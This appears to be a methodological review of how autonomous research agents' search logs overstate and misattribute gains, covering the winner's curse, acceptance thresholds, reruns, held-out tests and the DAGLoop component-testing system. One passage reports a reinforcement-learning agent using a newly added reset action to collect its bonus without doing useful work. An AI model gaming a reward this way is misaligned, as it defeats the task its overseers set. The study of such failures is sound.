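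The larger problem is the order of the changes. Suppose the feedforward layers are one change and the other 14 accepted changes of Phase 1 are another. If the removal test is taken at face value, all four combinations have a score:

| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedforward layers | 69.67% | 94.03% |
| With feedforward layers | 91.08% | 95.10% |

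The feedforward layers account for 21.41 of the 25.43 points gained (84%) when added first, but only 1.07 points (4%) when added last. The other changes account for the remaining 4.02 points in the first case and 24.36 in the second. The split depends on the order because either group of changes can produce most of the improvement without the other, and the part they share is counted toward whichever group is added first.

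In general, if v(S) is the score with a set of changes S, a log credits change i with

v(S before i, plus i) − v(S before i).

These differences always add up to the total gain, so a table of them looks like a breakdown of causes. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with the same problem in bank forecasts, calls such an attribution "exact along the selected path" but dependent on the order. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives a two-feature example in which the first feature gets all the credit.

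Both works recommend the Shapley value, which averages a change's contribution over every possible order. Here it credits the feedforward layers with (21.41 + 1.07)/2 = 11.24 points and the rest with 14.19. This division doesn't depend on the order in which the agent made the changes, but no experiment produced a gain of 11.24 points, and the number doesn't predict the effect of adding or removing the layers. An exact calculation for all 23 accepted changes on CIFAR-10 would also require scores for 2²³ combinations, about 8.4 million. A few designed ablations would show which parts the final model still needs.

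Safdar and Saadeldin write that the agent "almost always" proposed an ablation right after a success, but the log has few such ablations. Judging by the experiments' titles, the second is the only clear case. After other successes, the agent usually moved on to a new idea or took the same one further, as when it raised the learning rate, succeeded, and raised it again.

The attribution table doesn't quite match the log either. One accepted change enlarged the early feedforward layers and gained 0.58 points. The feedforward row doesn't include this gain, and the row where it would naturally belong, "other incremental" changes, totals only 0.47.

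### Settings that reversed between datasets

Three training settings had opposite effects on the two CIFAR datasets. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. Label smoothing trains the model to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct label. Drop-path randomly skips layers during training. All three make it harder for a model to memorize its training images.

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 5.8M parameters | CIFAR-100, 22M parameters |
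|---|---|---|
| Mixup | removing it gained 0.68 | restoring it gained 0.77 |
| Label smoothing | removing it gained 0.13 | restoring it gained 0.30 |
| Drop-path | removing it gained 0.46 | removing it lost 0.60 |

This is direct evidence that a retained change can be local. The agent had kept all three removals on CIFAR-10, but each was the wrong choice on CIFAR-100, at least judging by single runs.

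The three cases differ in strength. Label smoothing's 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the noise in a comparison of two runs, so its effect may never have reversed. The two mixup experiments tested different changes. On CIFAR-10 the agent removed mixup together with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and on CIFAR-100 it restored only a mild form of mixup. A later CIFAR-10 experiment is a closer match, since it added light mixup alone, and it lost 0.27 points. The direction is the same, but the evidence is weaker. The drop-path experiments are the best-matched pair, although the agent later restored a little drop-path on CIFAR-10, for gains of 0.04 and 0.03 points.

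The cause of these reversals is harder to establish. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so a model has more to gain from anything that discourages memorizing. The model trained on CIFAR-100 was also almost four times larger. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the mixup reversal to the number of classes and the drop-path reversal to the model's capacity. These two factors can't be separated using the log, but they could be by training the large model on CIFAR-10 and the small one on CIFAR-100. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that differences in training protocol may also be partly responsible. They suggest labeling each accepted finding with its dataset, model size, training length and image augmentation, so that a change in any of these triggers a retest.

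The kind of change worth searching for can depend on the data. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, ran 3,106 agent experiments on three types of sequence. On English text, architecture changes produced 81% of the improvement. On SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text, tuning only the learning rate and its schedule did better than the full search.

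### One attention head or several

Attention layers usually have several "heads" that make separate comparisons in parallel. The agent twice tried multiple heads in its channel attention and lost 1.13 and 0.36 points. It explained that splitting the spatial information among heads makes each one less effective at relating channels. Safdar and Saadeldin present this as their most instructive rediscovery, in which the agent followed the evidence against standard intuition. They add that XCiT uses a single head for the same reason.

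XCiT uses between 4 and 16 heads. El-Nouby and colleagues report that dividing the channels among them makes the model easier to train and "typically leads to improved results". Both findings can be true because they concern different operations. Each XCiT head compares a separate group of channels, while in the agent's explanation every head compares all the channels using only part of their spatial information. The agent tried grouping channels twice on CIFAR-100, once along with a deeper network, and lost 0.03 and 0.20 points. Those differences are too small to favor either approach.

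The single-head result wasn't new to the researchers either. In CAViT, Safdar and Saadeldin had argued that splitting channel attention into multiple heads dilutes the global information in each channel. Using one fixed seed, they reported lower accuracy with multiple heads on all five datasets, including a drop of 0.34 points on CIFAR-10. The agent had no literature tools when it first tested the idea, so it may well have reached its explanation independently. But it tested multiple heads as a change to a model that already used a single head, so its experiment confirmed a default that humans had chosen.

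The larger of the two losses is well outside the likely seed noise, so a component effect is plausible for this model. The claimed mechanism needs a different test. If splitting hurts because each head has too little spatial information, it should hurt less on larger feature maps, which contain more of it, but neither experiment varied feature map size. The second experiment also left a single head in the deepest stage, which may explain its smaller loss.

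A third paper, by Safdar and Saadeldin in November, repeats the explanation for ADViT. It lists the single head among the design's "ablated" choices, but its ablation tables don't vary the number of heads. The "internal covariate shift" explanation of batch normalization spread in much the same way.

Safdar and Saadeldin also list as a rediscovery that deeper models beat wider ones of the same size, and they cite four experiments that they call consistent. One of these is P2-H2, the experiment with the unexplained 84.11%. The agent later kept a change that made the final stage wider and shallower, for a gain of 0.01.

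### Literature access and the other confounded conclusions

The paper's best-known possible causal finding is that access to literature ended the plateau in Phase 1. Before the agent had this access, 5% of its experiments changed the code rather than only the settings, and afterwards 76% did. The acceptance rate rose from 21% during the plateau to 38%.

At the same time, however, the humans permitted code-level changes, required the agent to ground each idea in a source, and encouraged new mechanisms. The new permission alone could explain the jump in code changes, without any effect from the literature. The rise in acceptance, from 6 of 29 experiments to 8 of 21, is also uncertain. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

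The gains did not get bigger either. Excluding the feedforward layers, the average accepted change gained 0.29 points in Phase 1 and 0.19 in Phase 1b. According to a caption in the paper, code changes from Phase 1b dominate the smaller gains. But in the log, all of Phase 1b contributed 1.49 of the 5.51 points gained after the first experiment, and the paper's text puts the share of literature-derived code changes at about a quarter.

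Safdar and Saadeldin concede in their limitations section that crediting literature access "is not clean", and they recommend introducing each change separately. Elsewhere they are less careful and describe the plateau as a wall that the agent needed literature tools to break.

Their main conclusion, that the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's ability, has a similar problem. Any agent that obeys a rule to keep only improvements on a single incumbent will search cautiously, step by step, so part of the argument is true by construction. Comparing the importance of workflow and ability would require varying both, but they used one agent and one basic workflow. They also describe their division of the agent's habits into workflow-induced and inherent ones as qualitative.

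They generally limit their claims sensibly. They call the findings "scoped observations" from one agent, one problem and one run, with no human researcher for comparison, and they offer their recommendations as hypotheses to test. They also leave open how much of the stagnation came from a shortage of good designs and how much from the agent's caution. There is now some evidence on this question for ImageNet. Safdar and Saadeldin report that a version of ADViT without spatial attention, with about 17 million parameters, reached 79.06% after 100 epochs. The agent's best model, with 26.57 million parameters, reached 77.91% after the same number of epochs. Differences in the training recipes may account for some of the gap, but the agent probably still had room for improvement when its search stalled.

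## Keep-if-better loops: why retained gains are overstated

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept 23 changes on CIFAR-10, and 14 of them gained less than the likely noise in a comparison of two runs. Keeping whatever scores higher selects lucky candidates as well as good ones, so even over a long search, the logged gains are larger on average than the gains a second measurement would show. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item buys it.

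### Four identical candidates

Suppose an agent tries four candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent, whose score is known exactly. Each candidate's score includes normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The agent picks the highest score, and the highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate therefore appears, on average, 1.03 × 0.3 ≈ 0.31 points better than the incumbent. With sixteen candidates, the apparent gain is 1.77 × 0.3 ≈ 0.53 points. A rerun of the winner would show no gain, on average.

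Real candidates differ in quality, and the incumbent's score is noisy too. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, include both:

measured gain = true effect + shared error + individual error

The shared error comes mostly from the incumbent. If its recorded score was unlucky, every candidate in that round looks better by the same amount. The individual error affects only one candidate. Let e be the standard deviation of the individual errors, s the standard deviation of the true effects, and κ the average height of the best of K draws (1.03 for four). On fresh test data, the best-scoring candidate's measured gain then exceeds its true gain by an average of

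κ · e² / √(s² + e²).

Setting s = 0 gives the example above. If the true effects vary as much as the noise (s = 0.3), the best candidate leads the average one by 0.44 points, and half of that lead is real. If the true effects vary much more than the noise, the overstatement nearly disappears. The formula omits the shared error because that error averages to zero, at least until the agent decides whether to keep the winner.

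### What the acceptance rule adds

Autoresearch's agent tries one candidate at a time and keeps it if it beats the incumbent. κ is zero for a single candidate, but the log still overstates the gains because a change counts as an improvement only if its measured gain is positive. If seed noise gives each run a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.42 points.

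| True effect | Chance of acceptance | Average recorded gain if accepted | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.42 | 84% | +0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.34 | 0.34 |
| −0.42 | 16% | +0.22 | 0.64 |

A harmful change passes only if it gets a large lucky error, so the harmful changes that pass have the most exaggerated entries. In the last row, the overstatement is about 1.53 times the noise, which Hu and Tang derive for any candidate whose true loss equals one standard deviation.

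The true average effect of retained changes then depends heavily on the mix of proposals. Suppose nine in ten proposals make the model worse by 0.42 points and one in ten improves it by the same amount. Harmful changes would make up 63% of what the agent keeps. The log would show an average gain of 0.34 points per retained change, while the true average would be a loss of 0.11 points.

A higher threshold would help in this situation. If the noise in each comparison is independent, the best rule for a single decision is to accept a change only when its measured gain exceeds

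−μ · e² / s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a proposal and e now covers all the noise in the comparison. If proposals lose half a point on average, and the noise is as large as the spread of true effects, the agent should require a measured gain of half a point. Keep-if-better, also known as greedy acceptance, sets the threshold at zero. That is optimal only if the average proposal does neither good nor harm.

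### How often proposals help

Hu and Tang tested these ideas on language models that rewrite their own instructions, not on network designs. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a small selection set and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current one. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

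The noise in these loops comes mainly from the choice of test items, not from training seeds, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. A rewrite changes many answers at once, and the standard deviation of the measured gain is roughly 4 to 11 points with 16 items and roughly 1 to 3 points with 256.

In one set of runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. Only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, and their average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a larger or newer Qwen model to write them made little difference. When a round's winner was chosen on 16 items, it kept between 1% and 51% of its lead over the other candidates on the held-out items.

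These were small models, and a frontier agent editing training code may propose better changes. In AutoSOTA's logs, 43% of later changes improved the measured score, but some of those improvements may be noise, so the figure does not establish whether frontier agents propose better changes.

The formula's predictions were about right on average. With 16 selection items, changes accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points, and the model, adjusted for acceptance, predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the overstatement was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. Predictions for single settings were much further off (on Banking77, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0), though each setting had only four to six such changes. Hu and Tang therefore claim that the predictions agree with the results on average, not that they are calibrated.

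### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before starting another 336 runs, most of them with eight seeds for each combination of model, task and acceptance rule. The results did not support all of the hypotheses. The ± values in the table are standard errors.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More selection items shrink the gap between a loop's own score and its held-out accuracy | Supported: about 15 points smaller in three settings; 10.5 on Banking77, just short of significance |
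| More selection items raise held-out gains | Supported on TREC (+10.5 and +6.4 points), not on GSM8K (+1.6 ± 2.2) |
| Greedy loops with 16 items get worse on Banking77 | Not supported: −0.6 ± 0.7 points |
| A threshold calibrated on pilot runs beats greedy acceptance | Not supported: −2.1 ± 1.1 points |
| Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half beats greedy acceptance | Not supported: −1.6 ± 1.2 points |

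The clearest result is that the loops' scores overstated their accuracy. Loops that used 16 selection items finished with scores 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, greedy loops with 16 items raised their selection score by 12.5 points, but their held-out accuracy ended slightly below where it started.

The failure of the stricter acceptance rules is more surprising, since the theory recommends a higher threshold when most proposals are harmful. The calibrated threshold did help with isolated decisions. When Hu and Tang drew fresh items for each decision, a greedy choice based on 16 items lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while the calibrated rule raised it by 0.28. The calibrated rule helped mostly by rejecting changes. It accepted a change in 8% of decisions, against 44% for greedy acceptance, and more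 than half of the changes it accepted were harmful.

Over a whole run, the advantage vanished. One possible reason is that greedy acceptance becomes stricter by itself. A lucky incumbent keeps its inflated score on the reused selection set, and every later candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Consistent with this explanation, gains from changes accepted against an already selected incumbent were overstated by 5.2 points with 16 items, less than the 9.7 points predicted by the model for fresh data. In an exploratory test with one setting and three seeds, they drew a new selection set every round. The loop then accepted twice as many changes but gained less, 14.4 points compared with 21.3. They do not claim to have isolated the cause.

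The negative result for the calibrated threshold is fairly firm, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from −4.3 to +0.1 points, so a benefit of more than 0.1 points is unlikely. But the result applies to the rule as they built it. They later found that their formula for the pilot data had subtracted too much noise, which would make the threshold too strict for later rewrites, and the GSM8K pilot was a single run. They also disclose that they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 runs had finished. The paper's appendix lists each such deviation.

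A search can overstate its gains and still produce a good result. Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, a program that improves prompts by analyzing failures and returns the version with the best validation score. Starting from a good prompt and using 16 validation items, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. When Hu and Tang started it from a one-line prompt and compared validation sets of 16, 64 and 256 items on the same total budget, the held-out gains on TREC were 18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points. The smallest set gave the least accurate report, but it let GEPA try about ten times as many candidates, and the final prompts were about equally good.

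### PACE and the case for a stricter test

In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) identified the same weakness a few months earlier but was more optimistic about stricter rules. The agents were also small Qwen models with editable instructions. They used 40 questions for selection, and ZayxShawn checked each decision on a separate pool of 120. A retained change counted as false if accuracy on that pool did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

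In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful line, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Greedy acceptance usually found this improvement, but 30 to 42% of the changes it kept were false improvements. In another experiment, the agent's answers varied at random, as they often do in deployment, and there was no large improvement to find. Greedy acceptance still kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false improvements.

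PACE replaces the greedy rule with a betting test. The test starts with a stake of 1 and uses only questions that exactly one of the two versions answers correctly. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when the candidate is correct and by 0.5 when the incumbent is. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, so the loop can check the stake after every question and stop early. In the experiment with the planted improvement, PACE kept only that improvement.

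The two papers' error rates conflict less than they seem to. In Hu and Tang's main pre-registered comparison, greedy loops kept 330 changes, of which 102 (31%) lowered held-out accuracy. In ZayxShawn's planted-improvement experiment, the rate of harmful changes was 10 to 33%. The figures of 72 to 100% come from runs with little or nothing to find, where almost any retained change has to be false.

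The two sources disagree about how much greedy acceptance lowers accuracy. ZayxShawn reports that it lowered the weakest model's accuracy by 4.9 points over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.0. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss of 5.4 points on Banking77 in exploratory runs with three seeds, but the loss shrank to 0.6 points with eight new seeds. It is safer to conclude that greedy acceptance wastes effort and fills the log with false improvements, and that a net loss of accuracy is possible but not typical.

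The papers also differ on how much a loop loses by being strict. ZayxShawn calls the gate a sensible default "at no greater cost than greedy". That holds when fixing the planted flaw gains more than 50 points, which a few dozen questions can easily detect. When ZayxShawn made the flaw milder, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE 14. Hu and Tang tested two models on TREC, where loops improve through a series of smaller steps, and a conventional significance test with 16 items ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind greedy acceptance. They tried PACE's exact test only on isolated decisions. With 16 items it avoided greedy acceptance's losses but gained almost nothing, because a set that small rarely contains enough wins to pass.

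PACE's guarantee also covers only a single decision, not a whole run, as ZayxShawn says. Hu and Tang add that it no longer holds if the loop picks the best of several candidates before testing or reuses the same items from round to round. Most search loops at least reuse items.

### Rerunning small gains

A second run is the most direct check on a lucky score. In AutoScientists, an improvement within two standard deviations of seed noise needs a second seed before it can replace the incumbent. The rule requires an estimate of the noise, and Gao and colleagues obtain one without running extra experiments. Whenever a small gain triggers a rerun, the system stores both scores, and after three such pairs it computes

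σ = √( Σ(first score − second score)² / 2n ),

where n is the number of pairs. It fixes the value after five pairs, so that later data cannot change the standard for earlier decisions. Even with five pairs the estimate can easily be off by a third. The pairs are also not a random sample, since each one comes from a candidate whose first run narrowly beat the incumbent. Rerunning the unchanged baseline a few times would avoid that problem.

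Even with a good noise estimate, about a third of candidates identical to the incumbent would pass, largely because the incumbent's own score is noisy. The rule reruns the candidate but never the incumbent, so if chance made the incumbent's score worse, a candidate can easily beat it twice.

In one AutoScientists run, the agents started from a model that an earlier search had tuned on Karpathy's task. They accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730 bits per byte. The average gain was about 0.0007 per improvement, the same as the seed noise that Gao and colleagues measured separately. One of the seven is a "noise-floor recalibration of the starting champion", apparently a new measurement of an unchanged design. The total gain of 0.0047 is more than six times the noise and is probably real in part, although the agents used the same validation data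 to decide every step. Readers can't tell from the log which of the other six changes produced it.

Readers can check decisions like these only if the log records the seed and score of every run, including reruns, and the noise estimate used at the time. The log also needs to include small gains that failed confirmation, because their number is the best available guide to how many of the confirmed gains were luck.

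### Testing the finalists on new seeds

Repeating every promising run takes a lot of compute, so some researchers rerun only the best few candidates at the end. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this in a search for intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses a learning agent receives for events other than completing its task, such as seeing something new or picking up an object. Twelve numbers defined each reward. CMA-ES and random search each tried 120 candidates on two grid-world puzzles, with three seeds per puzzle, and scored each candidate by the agent's average success rate during training. Metoyer then retrained agents with the top three rewards from each method, using ten new seeds per puzzle.

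| Method | Search score | Score on new seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

Every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random-search finalist during the search, but the order reversed completely on new seeds. A report based on the search scores would have credited the wrong method with the better rewards.

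The winner's curse explains why the CMA-ES finalists' scores fell, but the random-search finalists' scores should then have fallen too. Metoyer points out that each batch of candidates shared a set of seeds and the re-evaluation used a different set, so some sets may have been easier. Differences between processors also added noise, but Metoyer tested neither explanation.

The reversal should not be given much weight, because the order changed again in a later measurement. Metoyer took the best re-evaluated candidate from each method and trained agents with it on 20 more seeds per puzzle. Averaged over the two puzzles, the random-search winner fell from 0.632 to 0.581, while the CMA-ES winner fell only from 0.596 to 0.593. Picking the best of three re-evaluated finalists is also a form of selection, so the winner's curse may have slightly inflated the re-evaluation score of 0.632. A log should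 therefore record the search, re-evaluation and final scores in separate fields, along with the seeds behind each score and the number of finalists.

Metoyer also labels each finding by when the plan for it existed. "Registered" marks tests fixed in a public, timestamped protocol before the search began. "Pre-specified descriptive" marks quantities that Metoyer had named before the data existed but without a formal test. Everything else is "exploratory/post hoc". In the registered tests, Metoyer predicted that the winning reward from CMA-ES would beat the one from random search on both training puzzles, and both tests failed. The same comparison succeeded on a third puzzle that the search had never used, and an account written afterwards could easily have mentioned only that success.

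One exploratory finding shows how a search log can mislead readers about causes. Across all 240 candidates, reward functions that gave the agent credit for dropping objects scored higher than those that penalized it, 0.296 against 0.201. Among the random-search candidates alone, they scored lower, 0.105 against 0.171. CMA-ES concentrates its later candidates around its early successes, so any feature of those successes appears in many high-scoring entries whether or not it helps. The log of any agent that builds on its own best candidate so far has the same bias. Metoyer treats the pooled result as unsupported, which was possible only because the study included candidates that no earlier result had influenced.

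### Keeping validation data out of the search

New seeds cannot correct a gain that exists only on the selection set. To address this, He and colleagues propose a protected test that returns only a general verdict to the search, because an agent could optimize a score. They cite an analysis of MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions, in which agents submitted the solution with the best validation score. Submitting the solution from the same search with the best hidden-test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference must be luck, because picking the highest test score is also subject to the winner's curse.

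A protected test can be small if it is used only to correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang set aside 64 items and scored just two versions on them, the starting instruction and the incumbent near the end of the run. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used with 16 items. The check removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still close to the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points, so one such check can show that a claimed 20-point gain is wrong but cannot confirm a gain of 5. Hu and Tang estimate that gains of a few points would require a few hundred items.

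Another correction uses only the log. Hu and Tang used the answers to each test item to estimate how much of each winner's lead was noise, then shrank the recorded gains accordingly. This removed nearly all of the average bias across all runs with 16 items. The correction was still wrong by up to 8.5 points on individual tasks, because it cannot detect an error that all the candidates share. It also cannot be made from a log that records only total scores.

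Using separate lists of items is also not enough to keep data apart. Hu and Tang found twelve TREC questions whose exact text appeared in both the held-out set and the pool from which the loops drew their data. The overlap affected at most two of the 600 held-out items in any run, and removing all twelve questions did not change the conclusions. They could check this because they had saved which items each run used.

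### When a better average hides a worse part

Reruns and held-out data can show that an average really improved, but not what happened to the individual cases behind it. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an agent improving a model of how much land wildfires burn worldwide. The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. The obvious correction was to lower the predictions, but that can ruin them for regions that do burn, such as the northern (boreal) forests.

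The agent produced two serious candidates of the same type.

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal regions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive correction | 0.6774 | −0.086 | rejected |
| Gentler correction | 0.6767 | −0.004 | accepted |

Keep-if-better would keep the aggressive version because it leads by 0.0007, a margin Srinivasan and Paragiri consider within noise. The global score doesn't show the boreal loss because improvements elsewhere offset it. For example, if a region had a tenth of the weight in an average, a gain of 0.01 everywhere else would cancel a drop of 0.086 there.

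Their remedy, which they call search discipline, is to require an account of each serious candidate's effects before anyone accepts it. The account lists where the candidate helps, where it harms and what stays the same, how each component of the score moved, and which permitted input separates the helped cases from the harmed ones. It also includes a limited test of that separation. The candidate then receives one of five labels:

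- a score winner has the best average but fails the detailed check
- a defended candidate does well on both
- a tradeoff repairs one part and damages another
- an informative failure rules out a direction
- a rejected shortcut breaks the rules of the task

The aggressive correction was a valid run with the highest score, so without these labels, a log of scores and "kept" or "discarded" decisions would make its rejection look like a mistake.

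Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the agent should not make this judgment about its own candidates, because it has been optimizing the average all along. In their system, a separate program monitors the run, has a separate language-model judge assess the evidence, and can overrule the agent's choice or restart a search the agent had ended. The judge is only partly independent, because it uses the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5. They present the fire example as one clean instance and leave open how often such checks would change an outcome.

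Detailed checks also have a selection problem, because someone who examines enough regions will find a few that got worse by chance and can reject almost any candidate on those grounds. Naming the important regions before the search and measuring the noise in each would limit this. The agent in the fire study never saw the regional groupings, which gave the regional scores some protection from inflation. But if the agent learns from the judge's objections which regions to repair, the regional scores become part of the selection process and can be inflated in the same way as the average.

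A breakdown also covers only the cases in the test. Metoyer added an action, absent from the search environment, that let the agent reset its internal needs and collect the bonus without doing anything useful. With the CMA-ES winner as its reward, the agent's average success on one training puzzle fell from 0.829 to 0.136. This failure could not have appeared in the search log, because all 240 candidates were evaluated without that action.

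## DAGLoop: testing which design decision produced a gain

Tests on new seeds and held-out data can establish that one design beats another, but not which of its changes is responsible, because the score belongs to the design as a whole. All of the improvement may come from one change while another does harm, or two changes may help only when used together. Distinguishing these cases requires running particular combinations of changes, and an agent that always builds on the incumbent never tries most of them.

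### The run missing from the invented log

Let f(S) be the score of the baseline with a set of changes S added. The conditional difference of a change i is the score with i added to a fixed configuration S, minus the score of S without it:

δ(i | S) = f(S and i) − f(S)

The same change can have a different δ for every S. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a design made of two changes, the scores of the baseline and the finished design do not even determine whether the second change helped or hurt. Suppose the agent in the invented log had made C's and D's changes in one step, raising the score from 80.0 to 81.5. Those two scores are consistent with either effect: if C's change alone scores 80.2, D's change adds 1.3 points, but if C's change alone scores 82.0, D's change lowers the score by 0.5 points.

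The log contains more information than that because the agent tried C first. It gives δ(C | baseline) = 0.2 and δ(D | C) = 1.3. But the role of C depends on the effect of D's change without C's, and nobody ran that test.

| Score of D's change alone | What D's change adds to the baseline | What C's change adds once D's is in place | Role of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.5 | +1.5 | 0 | idle |
| 80.0 | 0 | +1.5 | necessary |

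A score above 81.5 would mean that C is harmful. The two values in the table differ by five times the seed noise of 0.3 points, so a single extra run would usually distinguish them. Smaller effects need many more runs. Distinguishing a C that adds 0.2 points from one that adds nothing, with a standard error of 0.1 points, would take about 18 runs of each design.

Many agents also change several things at once, so their logs contain even fewer of these scores. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revised its own search tools, often several times before the next improvement. The paper calls the improvements that followed a revision "temporal associations", and such a record could hardly support a stronger claim.

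### How DAGLoop chooses what to compare

DAGLoop is a research agent built around conditional differences. A language model, the planner, splits a proposed method into design decisions and writes a specification for each. The specification gives the rationale, the expected effect, the conditions the effect requires, and an experiment. Before the experiment runs, the specification fixes the code change, procedure, quantity to measure and pass criterion. A second agent, the critic, checks whether the planned tests would assess the expected effects.

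The planner also declares which decisions depend on which. These dependencies form a directed acyclic graph (the DAG in the name), in which one-way arrows link the decisions without forming loops. To test a decision, the system builds a control from the baseline plus everything the decision depends on, directly or indirectly. The treatment is the same code with the decision added. If c depends on b, and b on a, the control for c includes a and b but no decisions from unrelated branches.

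Wang and colleagues use an example of two design decisions to explain why this is needed. The first builds a new representation of the data, and the second introduces a training objective that uses it. The representation may not improve the score by itself, so an agent that tests each decision separately would discard it and could then no longer test the objective.

DAGLoop tests the representation and the objective differently. A property check determines only whether the representation has the property that the objective needs. A performance test compares the representation plus the objective with the representation alone. The objective passes only if adding it improves the score by more than a preset margin and the score meets any other threshold in the specification.

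One of the paper's tasks illustrates both tests. The goal is to find a sequence of operations that forces a self-adjusting search tree to make as many rotations as possible. The agent first wrote a simulator of the tree, which passed its property check with zero mismatches. It then added a search procedure that used the simulator, and the number of rotations rose from 48,656 to 69,665.

When an effect needs several decisions at once, the planner groups them and the system tests them together. A pass is then evidence for the group as a whole, not for any single decision in it.

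DAGLoop keeps each result with the version of the decision that the agent tested, along with its expected effect, conditions and control code. If the agent later revises the representation, the old result for the objective remains in the log as a record of an earlier experiment, and the agent must test the objective again. After a crash, the agent returns to debugging. If a valid run misses its criterion, the agent reconsiders the expected effect or the design.

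Letting the agent rewrite its expectation and try again weakens the guarantee somewhat, because some attempts will pass by luck. DAGLoop then keeps the best of the passing attempts, so the winner's curse applies to components as well as to whole candidates. Wang and colleagues describe the criteria as filters for search decisions, which is fair. The log keeps every version, so a reader can at least count the attempts before a pass.

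The dependency graph is a more basic limitation. If the planner of the invented log declares that D depends on C, every control for D contains C, so the system never runs D without C, and a C that contributes nothing can stay in the design permanently. If the planner declares them independent, the system runs D's change alone. But if D needs C, D then fails its test and may be lost unless the planner groups the two. Either way, the planner has to guess whether D needs C before any run has tested it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence depends on the declared prerequisites.

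The component records contain an example. In a task that matches rows between two tables, the first component was a new hash table, which passed a property check. The second, a new way of scanning the rows, cut the running time from 74.8 seconds to 0.038. The second component appears to have made the program almost 2,000 times faster, but the record has no run that pairs it with the original hash table.

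Some of the other recorded gains are tiny. In an encryption task, the second component saved 0.0009 seconds out of 0.0467. The finished program, assembled from the same two components, ran another 0.0005 seconds faster in the official evaluation, so measurement variation alone may account for more than half of a difference that small.

### The scores, and what they leave open

Wang and colleagues tested DAGLoop on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 tasks, such as speeding up programs and training models, scored from 0 to 1. Using the language model GLM-5.2 at maximum reasoning effort, DAGLoop averaged 0.6459, compared with 0.5831 for Terminus-2, a general-purpose agent with the same model. DAGLoop scored higher on 19 tasks, tied on seven and scored lower on ten. If neither agent were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven.

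Two tasks on which Terminus-2 scored almost zero account for about three-quarters of the gap. On the other 34, DAGLoop leads by an average of 0.015. DAGLoop was run only once per task, and Terminus-2 twice. The evidence is better with reasoning switched off, where both agents had two runs per task. DAGLoop led by 0.09 to 0.12 with each of three models, and the same two tasks account for less than half of each lead. Both agents ran without a time limit, so some of DAGLoop's advantage may come from running more experiments.

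To find out which parts of DAGLoop matter, Wang and colleagues compared four versions on six of the tasks, with two runs each.

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full DAGLoop | 0.537 |
| Chronological history in place of structured records | 0.517 |
| Components tested separately, without their prerequisites | 0.500 |
| Whole candidates only, no component tests | 0.491 |

Component tests that ignore prerequisites recover only about a fifth of the difference between the last row and the first, which supports the paper's main idea. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main benchmark, the full system averaged 0.502 on the same six tasks with the same model, so its mean moved by 0.036 between two sets of runs, about as much as it lost without the prerequisites. The order of the four versions is still identical on all six tasks, which is surprisingly regular for two-run averages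 this variable. The versions started from the same literature search and baseline for each task, which removes some of the variation.

All of these numbers measure how well the agent searches, not whether the explanations in its records are true. A wrong explanation can still lead to a good next proposal. Checking the explanations would require taking a sample of the decisions that DAGLoop marked as supported, rerunning the control and treatment for each with new seeds, and counting how many of the effects recur.

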